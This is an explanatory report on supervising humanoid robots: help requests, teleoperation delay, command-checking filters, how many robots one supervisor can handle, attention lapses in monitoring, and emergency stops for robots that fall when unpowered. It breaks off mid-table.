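The learned policy led to fewer alerts and more exploration, but people didn't trust the robot any more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people understood the timer more easily because it responded to things they could see, such as the robot stopping. Spot was exploring rather than handling objects, so the percentages may not apply to humanoids, but predicting whether help will be useful would be just as valuable for them.

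Other systems use different triggers. *Assistron* (2026) describes a system that gives a person control of the gripper whenever the robot moves from reaching to delicate contact. That may suit someone operating one assistive robot, but in the ZhaoFeng workshop it would call a person for every part. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates unclear instructions from missing skills. The robot can ask the user which of two cups an instruction refers to, but if it has never learned to grip that kind of cup, an answer won't help and engineers have to retrain it.

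### What a useful request contains

Jiang and colleagues' timer sent a generic message asking the operator to intervene, which left the operator to find out why. A better request would save the controller most of that work. For the jammed tote, it might read: "The tote is caught on the left rail of conveyor 3. Two pushes failed. I estimate a 20% chance of freeing it without help. I can hold for four minutes, then I will lower the tote to the floor and wait."

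The request should include pictures from before and after the jam, since a single image of a tilted tote doesn't show how it got there. Each picture needs a timestamp because a frozen video looks the same as a robot standing still. The operator's display described in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows the age of the live image for this or a similar reason. The request should also list what the robot has already tried, so that the controller doesn't repeat it.

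A confidence figure is useful only if it matches the robot's record. When a robot reports a 20% chance of success, it should succeed in about one such case in five. Engineers should check this on the site's own objects, because Karli and colleagues' predictions became much worse in new conditions. A controller with two requests can use the time left on each to decide which to answer first.

The request should also state what the robot will do if nobody answers. If the robot will lower the tote and wait, a missed request delays the work. But if it will try pushing harder, a controller who doesn't know this could authorise a risky movement simply by being away from the desk.

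### How far a robot moves during a delay

A remote controller sees an event only after the video arrives, and the robot responds only after the command has travelled back. If the robot moves at speed $v$, the distance it covers in the meantime is

$$d=v\,(t_{\text{video}}+t_{\text{person}}+t_{\text{command}})$$

The robot then needs more distance to stop. The table gives $d$ for three total delays.

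| Movement | 80 ms | 500 ms | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reach, 0.25 m/s | 2 cm | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Walking, 1 m/s | 8 cm | 50 cm | 2 m |
| Brisk walking, 1.5 m/s | 12 cm | 75 cm | 3 m |

In November 2026, Unitree claimed a delay of 80 milliseconds for a system in which humanoids copy an operator's punches and somersaults. According to UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026), that figure is for a "dynamic" mode, and the standard mode takes about 100 ms. Unitree hasn't published how it measured the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether the figure includes sending video back to the operator or transmission over a long-distance network. The company advises people to stay at least two to three metres from the robots.

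The claim is plausible for a robot in the same building. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid system with a delay of 54 ms when cameras track the operator over a wired connection, and 64 ms with a wireless headset. Its developers filmed the operator and the robot together and measured how long the robot's hand lagged behind the operator's during a repeated movement. The same method, applied to published videos of ten earlier systems, gave delays from about 178 ms to more than 700 ms. *Teleopit* (2026), which also relies on video, reports 50 to 150 ms over Wi-Fi.

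These figures mostly cover the delay between the operator's movement and the robot's response, not the time the operator needs to see an event and react. Companies can also quote narrower measurements. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) timed how quickly the robot acknowledged commands and notes that this doesn't capture the full visual delay. A buyer comparing two robots should therefore ask where each measurement starts and ends.

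Over longer networks, the delay approaches or exceeds half a second. For robots that steer wires through blood vessels, *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) reports median one-way delays of 8 to 392 ms for commands and 13 to 523 ms for video, depending on the network. If the two highest figures applied at once and the operator took a quarter of a second to react, a walking robot would cover about 1.2 metres before it received the command. The total time in the warehouse lane example is two seconds.

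Delay also makes the work harder. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), earlier studies of remote surgery found little harm up to 100 ms, but more errors and longer operations above 300 ms. Performance can also drop suddenly. In a simulated driving task described in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), lane keeping collapsed when the video delay rose from 150 to 225 ms. An automatic controller was steering, however, and a person might have slowed down. In the simulations in *TEAR* (2026), longer delays mainly slowed a remote task, while severe data loss made it fail more often. *TEAR* proposes keeping a control policy on the robot that can continue the task when the connection is poor.

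Maniformer recommends a delay below about 100 ms and warns that the slowest body part, often the gripper, waist or base, limits how quickly the robot can respond. Some corrections are best left to the robot at any realistic delay. On tasks with continuous contact, arms that yielded to force succeeded every time, while arms that held rigidly to the commanded position succeeded 80 to 87% of the time. Yielding also cut peak contact forces by more than half. With the jammed tote, the arm would give way when it met the rail, before the remote operator had seen the contact.

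### Checking the person's commands

A remote operator can also give the wrong command. Liu and colleagues studied a humanoid operating an electrical switch mounted beside another of the same type, where a wrong command could be serious. They added a filter between the operator's commands and the robot, a Unitree G1.

Before each series of attempts, the robot stood still while its head camera recorded the switches and the wall, which the software represented as boxes. The operator chose a target switch and the software removed its box from the forbidden area. About 50 times a second, the filter then checked whether a command would bring the tool too close to a remaining box. If $h$ is the distance left before the tool comes within 5 cm of a box, each command has to satisfy

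$$h_{\text{next}}\geq(1-0.35)\,h$$

The tool can cover at most 35% of the remaining distance in one cycle, so it slows as it approaches and can't go closer than 5 cm. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the closest permitted arm movement. If the operator keeps pushing at the boundary, the arm returns to its starting pose and stays there until the operator recalibrates and restarts it.

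An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset made six attempts with the robot standing in each of two positions. Each time, the operator tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong one. The robot operated the target in 10 of 12 attempts. Both failures came when the operator changed targets and the arm couldn't reach the new one properly. The tool never operated the wrong switch or touched anything by accident, and the arm returned automatically in 11 attempts. The filter altered about 8% of the commands in one position and 27% in the other, where the robot stood closer to the wall.

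In the remaining attempt, the tool moved past the edge of the modelled box and the software could no longer calculate a safe direction. The filter had no time limit on such a hold, so the arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a manual return. Freezing was reasonable next to a switch but would be dangerous next to a trapped hand.

Liu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered control only in simulation, where the robot pressed a button with its finger. The robot completed the task safely in 5 of 9 runs with unfiltered commands and in all 9 with the full filter. These results don't measure how often real operators make mistakes, because six of the nine inputs contained deliberate errors. The full filter also limited which part of the finger could touch the button, a limit the physical robot didn't have. A simulated version without that limit was safe in only 6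 runs.

The switches carried no power, and the robot stood still while the operator moved only its arms. The map of the scene was also fixed, so a worker who reached towards the panel wouldn't have appeared in it. In the simulation, the robot couldn't press the button at all when its map was outdated and wrong by five degrees.

The experiment is still a good reason to check a human controller's commands just as a site would check a model's. The filter caught a physical mistake that might come from poor aim or a delayed picture. It would not have stopped an operator who selected the wrong switch as the target, because selecting a switch removed its protection.

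### Training and working conditions of remote operators

Controlling a humanoid well takes weeks of practice. In the Maniformer study, six operators who controlled robots while watching a screen went from 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. Beginners tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several together. Better equipment also helps. When software controlled the waist and the operator's headset controlled the head and base, picking an item off the floor and putting it on a table took 17 seconds instead of 36.

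The operator's skill also affects how long a robot stays stuck. Jiang and colleagues built simulated novices and experts from the behaviour of 27 real operators. Under the timer rule, a robot took an average of 101 seconds to recover with a novice's help and 71 seconds with an expert's.

Much of the current work is recording training data, which is monotonous. Fernando Flores, who operates robot arms at Encord, told the Los Angeles Times that he can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, and that the repetition can cause discomfort. Maniformer also reports that operators could work for about 62 minutes at a screen before feeling discomfort, but only 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. An eight-hour shift in a headset would therefore require frequent breaks or rotating staff.

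Recording demonstrations also prepares people poorly for takeovers. When Flores spills the coffee, he deletes the attempt, because customers usually want examples without mistakes. A takeover begins after something has gone wrong, often with the robot in an awkward position and no option to start again. Employers who move data collectors into takeover work should have them practise on jammed totes and half-finished grasps.

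Encord plans to open a teleoperation centre in Hayward, California. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects hundreds of operators there to learn where the robots fail, and then expects to move the work to cheaper places abroad or in the American Midwest. Tutor Intelligence, which collects data with 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts, already has operators in Mexico and the Philippines as well as ten in Boston. Companies send the work abroad for lower wages, but this means strangers in another country may see inside a customer's home, and the distance adds an unavoidable delay. Manila is about 13,500 km from Boston, and light in an optical fibre takes nearly 70 ms to travel that far. The round trip alone would exceed the Maniformer team's 100 ms target, even before the cameras, software and operator add any delay.

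## How many robots one person can supervise

Teleoperation requires one worker per robot, so humanoids save much labour only when each person supervises several. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can keep working effectively the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot works well alone and how long each intervention takes.

### Deriving fan-out from two times

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall of Brigham Young University developed the measure with colleagues in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. A robot works unattended for a neglect time, $NT$, before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The person then spends an interaction time, $IT$, getting it working properly again. One cycle lasts $NT+IT$ and occupies the person for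 $IT$ of it, so the robot attention demand is

$$\text{RAD}=\frac{IT}{NT+IT}$$

If each robot takes up a quarter of a person's time, the person has time for four. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

$$\text{Fan-out}=\frac{1}{\text{RAD}}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the same formula by counting how many interventions fit into one neglect time. If a robot works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help, the person can help three other robots during those 12 minutes, and so can supervise four in total.

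Neglect time depends not only on the robot but also on the job, the surroundings and the performance the manager will accept. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can lengthen its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next point where it needs help. A company could therefore advertise more robots per supervisor just by slowing its robots down. Trust matters too, because people who don't trust a robot intervene before they need to.

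Researchers can also measure fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team's output stops rising. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Stephen Wood found that the benefit levelled off at about eight simulated robots in a search task. They expected the limit to differ for other tasks.

### Waiting time and lost awareness

The basic formula works only if the person starts helping as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a robot spends waiting, $WT$:

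$$\text{Fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

A robot may wait because the person is busy with another robot, or because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones followed planned routes to their targets, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Busy operators accounted for an average of 35 seconds of waiting, and problems the operators hadn't noticed accounted for 264 seconds. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

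More help from the software wasn't always better. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but the predicted capacity still fell by 36%. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but the original formula omits the source of the largest delay.

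This problem should be smaller with humanoids that request help than with drones that get help only when somebody notices they need it. But when a robot's software misses a failure, the supervisor still has to spot it without an alert.

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), working with humanoid soccer robots, noted in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula also leaves out false alarms. A supervisor has to check each false alarm before dismissing it, which takes time away from robots that need help.

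### Twenty robots and one supervisor

The success rate and pace reported at ZhaoFeng imply that each robot fails about once every half hour. If one person supervises 20 such robots, each robot asks for help every 30 minutes on average, and each answer takes one minute on average, the supervisor receives 40 requests an hour and is busy about 67% of the time.

That leaves 20 free minutes an hour, but robots still have to wait because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at an average rate $\lambda$, the supervisor can answer them at an average rate $\mu$, and both the gaps between requests and the lengths of the answers vary at random. (The model uses an exponential distribution for both, which means many short times and a few long ones.) The mean wait before the supervisor starts to help is

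$$W=\frac{\lambda/\mu}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is two-thirds of a request per minute and $\mu$ is one answer per minute, so the mean wait is two minutes. A third of the requests get an immediate answer, but about one in six waits more than four minutes. The robot with the jammed tote could hold its position for only four minutes, so it would sometimes give up before anyone answered.

This is an open queue, where requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are waiting. In a real fleet, a robot that is waiting for help doesn't send another request, so the queue grows more slowly. A finite-fleet model accounts for this. For 20 robots that each work alone for 30 minutes on average between interventions, it gives a shorter mean wait of about 1 minute 16 seconds. The table compares the two models for fleets of different sizes. Its last two columns use the finite-fleet model.

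| Robots | Mean wait, open queue | Mean wait, finite fleet | Supervisor busy | Robots working on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 s | 23 s | 32% | 9.6 |
| 20 | 2 min | 1 min 16 s | 62% | 18.6 |
| 30 | Grows without limit | 3 min 35 s | 87% | 26.0 |
| 40 | Grows without limit | 9 min 35 s | 99% | 29.6 |

At 30 robots, requests would fill the supervisor's entire hour, and the backlog in the open queue would keep growing. The finite fleet avoids this only because about four robots are always idle. Adding ten robots puts fewer than four more to work, the same levelling-off that Olsen and Wood saw in their experiment.

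The basic fan-out formula gives 31 robots for this example, but a supervisor with that many would have almost no time to rest or check on robots that hadn't asked for help. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance became significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit would allow about 22 robots. Their corrected formula, which includes the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor, gives a lower number. Since that wait depends on the size of the fleet, the number has to satisfy both the formula and the finite queue, which happens at 16 or 17 robots. If the supervisor also took two minutes on average to notice each problem, the number would fall to about ten.

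False alarms could use up the remaining time. In the toy-kitchen experiments by Karli and colleagues, only about a third of one method's requests were justified. At that rate, the 40 real requests an hour would come with 80 unnecessary ones. Even at 15 seconds each, dismissing those would take the supervisor another 20 minutes and leave no free time.

All these figures also depend on robots failing independently. A network fault that stopped the whole fleet at once would produce far longer waits.

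The mean wait in the open queue is two minutes. That only delays the work if the robot is standing safely with a tote in its hands, but a robot arm moving at one metre a second reaches a worker one metre away in a second. Assigning one supervisor to each robot would remove the queue, but not the two seconds or so that the remote controller lost in the warehouse lane example. No staffing ratio therefore makes a remote supervisor a reliable defence against a collision, so that protection has to come from sensors on or near the robot.

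### Ratios that researchers and companies report

Experimental results vary widely with the task. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled one to 12 drones or one to eight ground vehicles. In the search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan its own steps and 1.66 when it couldn't. Each robot therefore took up 43% of a person's time in the first case and 60% in the second, which left too little for a third robot in either.

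A July 2026 estimate looks far more favourable. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained a robot arm on four jobs, including fitting a disk over a rod. The arm practised each job and then undid it to set up the next attempt. When it failed to reset the scene, a person did so. On the disk task, the person spent 21 seconds on this during 2,472 seconds of robot work. If ten robots did the same at once, they would take up

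$$10\times\frac{21}{2472}\approx 8.5\%$$

of one operator's time. The same calculation gives 22.3% for the task with a brush, 23.6% for a computer mouse and 30.8% for a test tube.

Qiao and colleagues say that they didn't run ten robots and that an average doesn't limit how long a robot might wait when several need help at once. The figures are also optimistic for paid work because failures at the main job didn't count as interventions. The arm was practising, so it could try again. Its success rate across the four jobs rose from 40% to 70%, and a factory with a 30% failure rate would need people to deal with the failures as well as the resets. A remote supervisor would probably also take longer than someone at the table to put a dropped disk back.

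Even an accurate ratio of robots to supervisors covers only part of the human work. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated staff who loaded the robots, received deliveries, coordinated the work, recovered stuck robots and cleaned them. A hospital that counted only remote supervisors would miss most of this work. One robot needed about 29 minutes of support a day, and four needed 96 to 100 minutes. With two robots, the mean wait for support was 1.9 or 2.8 minutes, depending on how the software assigned the deliveries. Every simulated fleet delivered late more often than human staff did alone, although with two robots the difference was less than half a percentage point.

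Driverless taxis offer a comparison from a much larger fleet. After Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how people help their cars remotely, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty, though fewer than 3,000 may be on the road at once. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, or about one employee for every ten vehicles. A factory that runs humanoids day and night would also have to count the staff on every shift.

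Waymo's agents answer specific questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour (3 km/h), which may count as driving, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. These agents have a narrower job than a controller who must free a jammed tote with a robot's hands, and each answer probably takes less time.

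Outsiders can't calculate the neglect time of a Waymo car from these figures, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The staffing numbers only set an upper limit. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 agents were busy every minute, they could give less than two minutes of help per ride on average. The real figure could be close to that or a tiny fraction of it.

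### Why people watch reliable machines poorly

Supervisors miss problems when they have too many robots to watch, but also when they have too little to do. During the Second World War, radar operators on long patrols missed signals from submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by asking volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Psychologists call this loss of attention the vigilance decrement.

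Complacency is a different problem, in which people stop checking a machine because it has always worked. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues demonstrated it in 1993 with people who did several tasks at once on a flight simulator while an automated system looked for engine faults. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. A humanoid that drops a tote every half hour therefore keeps its supervisor more alert than one that drops a tote every month.

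In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines don't remove the difficulty of supervising them. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave that person the parts they couldn't automate, which are usually the hardest. Someone who rarely does the job by hand loses the skill, yet has to take over when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training their operators.

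If engineers made the robots in the 20-robot example a hundred times more reliable, the supervisor would receive a request every two and a half hours instead of every minute and a half. The employer could keep the fleet at 20 and pay someone to sit through long stretches without requests. Or it could increase the fleet to 2,000 robots, which would keep the supervisor as busy as before. But the supervisor would then have an average of 1.8 seconds an hour for each robot, and couldn't know what most of them were doing or what their sites looked like.

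Giving each supervisor fewer robots doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The car had a safety driver whose only job was to watch it. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone and criticised Uber for doing too little to guard against complacency.

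Experiments with robots suggest the same, though few last long enough to test boredom. In the ThriftyDAgger study, for example, operators got worse results when they watched continuously than when they waited for the robots' requests. *Attune* (2026), which describes a tool for studying where remote operators look, notes that operators in mature deployments can spend long periods immersed in camera feeds. It cites evidence that badly designed displays misdirect their attention. Cummings and Mitchell warn that an operator who has lost track of a vehicle can take seconds to minutes to notice that it needs help.

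Giving supervisors something useful to do may help. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) attributes poor performance partly to a lack of engagement with the task. Earlier work by the same researchers found that a single operator did better when able to change both the overall goal and the actions of individual robots. In a humanoid fleet, this would mean letting the same person act as director and controller, so that planning the work keeps them familiar with the robots they may have to rescue. But planning can also take up too much of their attention, as it did for the drone operators who became absorbed in scheduling.

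An employer can also measure how well supervisors pay attention. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how many the screeners miss, which also keeps them alert. Fleet software could test supervisors the same way by showing them recordings of robot failures. These tests would add to a supervisor's workload, but without them, an employer whose robots rarely fail would have almost no evidence that the supervisor would notice a failure.

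### Whether robots will always need supervisors

Erik Nieves co-founded Plus One Robotics, which sells warehouse robots with remote human supervisors. He thinks human oversight will be permanent but that each person will supervise a growing number of robots. His company profits if he is right, but there is a good argument for his view. Warehouses keep receiving new products and damaged packaging, so robots keep encountering unfamiliar items. Even a small failure rate also produces many failures in a large fleet. If 1,000 robots worked at ZhaoFeng's pace and succeeded 99.9% of the time, they would still fail about 96 times an hour, enough to occupy two people.

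Others expect autonomy to make routine supervision unnecessary. They can point out that two people for 1,000 robots is a small cost, and that robots could refer failures to workers already on site, much as office staff clear a paper jam without a remote printer supervisor. Robots also improve with use. *Mulligan* (2026) describes robots that learned while an operator corrected their mistakes. Operators generally controlled the robots for a smaller share of the time as training continued, and together they and the robots completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three tasks.

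Nieves's side can fairly reply that the operator in those experiments still supervised every attempt from start to finish, even as interventions became less frequent. To save that labour, a company needs to know that the robot will detect its own failures, which is harder to establish than a high success rate. Companies are also likely to give more capable robots harder jobs, which will raise the failure rate again. Bower (2026), in *Robots don't run themselves*, argues that the workforce already limits large deployments more often than the robots do, but he is an executive at a company that supplies such workers and gives no staffing ratios to support the claim.

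Critics of both positions object that a nominal supervisor can reassure the public without making anyone safer. Markey's office argues that the taxi companies' secrecy hides how much their cars still depend on people, and questions their assurance that the driving software would ignore dangerous advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant answered the car's request with incorrect information.

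Companies can reasonably reply that supervisors are useful even if they can't prevent every accident. A supervisor who can't stop the first collision may still halt the other robots before they repeat it, decide when it is safe to restart, or notice that the same shelf causes trouble every morning. These are good reasons to employ supervisors, but they don't answer the critics if a company also lists them as protection for workers who share a floor with the robots.

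For the next few years, the evidence favours Nieves on remote help. Waymo runs thousands of cars without drivers but still keeps about 70 people on duty to respond to their requests for guidance. Its agents also show that permanent help doesn't require constant watching. The case for constant watching is much weaker, because people do it badly and react too slowly to prevent most collisions. A humanoid company that wants credit for its supervisors could publish how often each robot requests help, how long the slowest 1% of responses take, and how many deliberately planted failures its supervisors miss.

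## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A supervisor who sees a robot about to hurt someone has to be able to stop it, and on most machines that means cutting the power. Agilent's *Direct Drive Robot User Guide* instructs users of a laboratory robot to press a red button in an emergency, which cuts the power and stops the robot. But the X2, a two-legged robot 1.31 metres tall, falls when its power is cut. AgiBot warns in the X2's manual that an emergency stop takes the force out of every joint, so the robot collapses. Owners are supposed to use this stop only in an emergency and to keep the robot inside a protective frame.

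### Stop categories and the fail-passive gap

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, to avert or reduce harm. A protective stop is triggered by a safety device, such as a light curtain, which reacts when somebody breaks a row of light beams. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to bring a machine to rest, called stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine and cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on.

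Category 0 suits an industrial arm because the arm is bolted to the floor and springs clamp its joint brakes when the power is cut, so it stays put even if its software has crashed. Category 1 is better for a heavy spindle that would coast for a long time unless the motor slowed it, and category 2 is better for a short pause. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it must end with the power off.

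When a humanoid loses power mid-stride, its fall releases energy equal to $mgh$, where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is how far its centre of mass drops. For an 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 90 cm, that is about 700 joules, roughly the energy of a 7 kg bowling ball dropped from ten metres. A person underneath would absorb only part of it. Some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg), and Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in Mint that one without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers say they don't know of any deaths or serious injuries caused by humanoids.

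Brakes like those in an industrial arm wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot whose joints lock in mid-stride topples. A robot with locked joints can tip over even when it is standing still. AgiBot's X2 has a mode in which it stands with its joints locked, and the company tells the operator to hold the robot by the handle on its back in case it tips.

Every machine needs a safe state, a condition it must reach after a fault or stop command so that it harms nobody. An industrial arm is fail-passive, meaning it reaches its safe state when it loses power. A walking humanoid's safe state is standing in balance, which requires its battery, sensors, software and motors to keep working. Inspectors can certify a stop that cuts the power, but they have no established way to certify one that depends on a robot's balance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the fail-passive gap in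 *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

### What Siemens built and measured

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 to find out where existing methods stop working. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two workstations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller (an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults) sent a stop command over a wireless link. The robot had to come to a balanced standstill and stay there until a person had cleared the cell and acknowledged the stop on a screen.

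Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing, with failure rates, that a safety function will work when needed. Engineers divide the function into detection, evaluation and reaction, and give each a rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would prevent the stop. The total helps determine the function's performance level, a reliability grade from a to e, with e the highest. Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with an older Siemens design for an ordinary machine. The table gives that design's dangerous failures per hour under two standards.

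| Part of the safety function | Equipment in the older design | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total amounts to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, and the design meets the requirements for the top grade under both standards. A contactor is a heavy-duty switch. With two in series, the power still goes off if one sticks, and the controller checks both to detect a stuck switch.

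The humanoid cell has no contactors, so stopping the robot depends on the wireless link, a program on the robot's own computer that receives the stop command, and the software that keeps the robot balanced. The computer is an ordinary commercial one with no safety rating, and nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing software. Without that figure, engineers could calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the safety controller, but not for the whole stop function.

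Ding and colleagues also added up how long a stop takes.

| Step | Source of the figure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | Data sheet | 11 ms |
| The safety input registers the signal | Chosen setting | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller processes it | Measurement | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless link delivers the command | Measurement and chosen time limit | 30–39 ms, limit 192 ms |
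| The robot's computer receives it | Measurement | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to rest | Video measurement | 0.3–1.0 s |

The reported worst-case response time is about 1.1 seconds, which is the sum of the longest times if the wireless link takes 39 milliseconds. But the link can be slower. Its watchdog timer stops the robot only if no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, so a command could arrive almost that late without triggering it. Counting the full 192 milliseconds raises the worst case to about 1.27 seconds. A robot that kept moving at one metre a second for that long would cross most of the cell's 1.5-metre width. The response time also determines how far the light curtain has to be from the robot. The robot itself, which nobody can yet certify, accounts for about 80% of the worst case.

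Ding and colleagues report trial-by-trial success only for stops that followed a lost connection. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The system responded correctly to this common fault, but 12 trials are too few to rule out rare falls. If the trials were independent, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

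The plan also included people breaking the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, and emergency stops during walking and handling. Ding and colleagues don't report success rates for any of these tests. They left false alarms, tolerance of lost data and stopping distance at different speeds for a later study. They didn't recalculate the failure rates for the equipment in their own cell, and they explicitly don't claim that the whole system meets performance level e. The cube weighed almost nothing, so the results don't show how a robot would stop while holding a 16 kg tote out in front of it.

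Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to a category 1 stop because the robot uses its motors to come to rest. But it also needs them to stay upright afterwards, so unless something later removes the power, the stop looks more like category 2, which isn't acceptable as an emergency stop.

### Why an abrupt stop can cause a fall

When a walking robot's feet stop, its body keeps moving. To come to rest, the robot has to put a foot far enough ahead to brake. In the simplest model of walking, which treats the body as a single weight on top of a weightless leg, the right place for the foot is called the capture point. Its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

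$$x=v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $h$ is now the height of its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 70 cm high, the capture point is 8 cm ahead at 0.3 metres a second, 27 cm at one metre a second and 80 cm at three. At the lowest speed, the robot may already have a foot there and can simply stop. At one metre a second it probably has to take another step, and at three metres a second a small robot would need several.

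If the software freezes the legs instead, the body tips over the toes. Ding and colleagues point out that a harder stop is not always safer. Braking too hard disturbs the robot more than its balance controller can correct, and the robot falls on the person the stop was meant to protect. Engineers have to find the shortest stop that keeps the robot upright, a problem that doesn't arise with an industrial arm.

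Stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so a site has to plan for the slowest case. The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest, but Ding and colleagues don't give separate times for stops in mid-step.

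### Predicting whether a stop will work

Whether a humanoid can stop safely changes from moment to moment, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict it. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, describe one such system, PRISM, which Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens developed. It works with a fallback controller, software that takes over after a stop command and tries to bring the robot to a safe pose, standing with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. If $x$ is the robot's state when the command arrives, including its joint angles and speeds, the chance of success is

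$$V(x)=\Pr(\text{safe pose reached in time, without a fall or collision}\mid x)$$

A state counts as stoppable if $V(x)$ is at least a chosen threshold, $\alpha$. The network estimates $V(x)$ continuously while the robot works. In the proposed design, the robot stops as soon as the estimate drops below $\alpha$, even if nobody has pressed a button, so that the stop still has a good chance of working.

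Training such a network takes thousands of stops, and the many failures among them would wreck a real robot. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded the robot's state at many moments during normal work. They loaded each state into a simulator, triggered the fallback controller and noted whether it succeeded. Each simulated stop shows only success or failure, but a network trained on enough of them learns to estimate the probability of success.

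The robot can stop easily from most moments in normal work, so sampling all moments equally wastes effort. PRISM uses importance sampling instead. After each round of training, it finds where the network's predictions were worst and takes more samples from those parts of the robot's movements. It also keeps some samples from everywhere else so that training still covers ordinary states.

In the tests, a G1 took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. The table compares PRISM with even sampling. A run is one complete performance of the task, and each labelled state is the starting point of one simulated stop.

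| Source of the states | Training method | Labelled states | Stoppable states identified | Unstoppable states identified |
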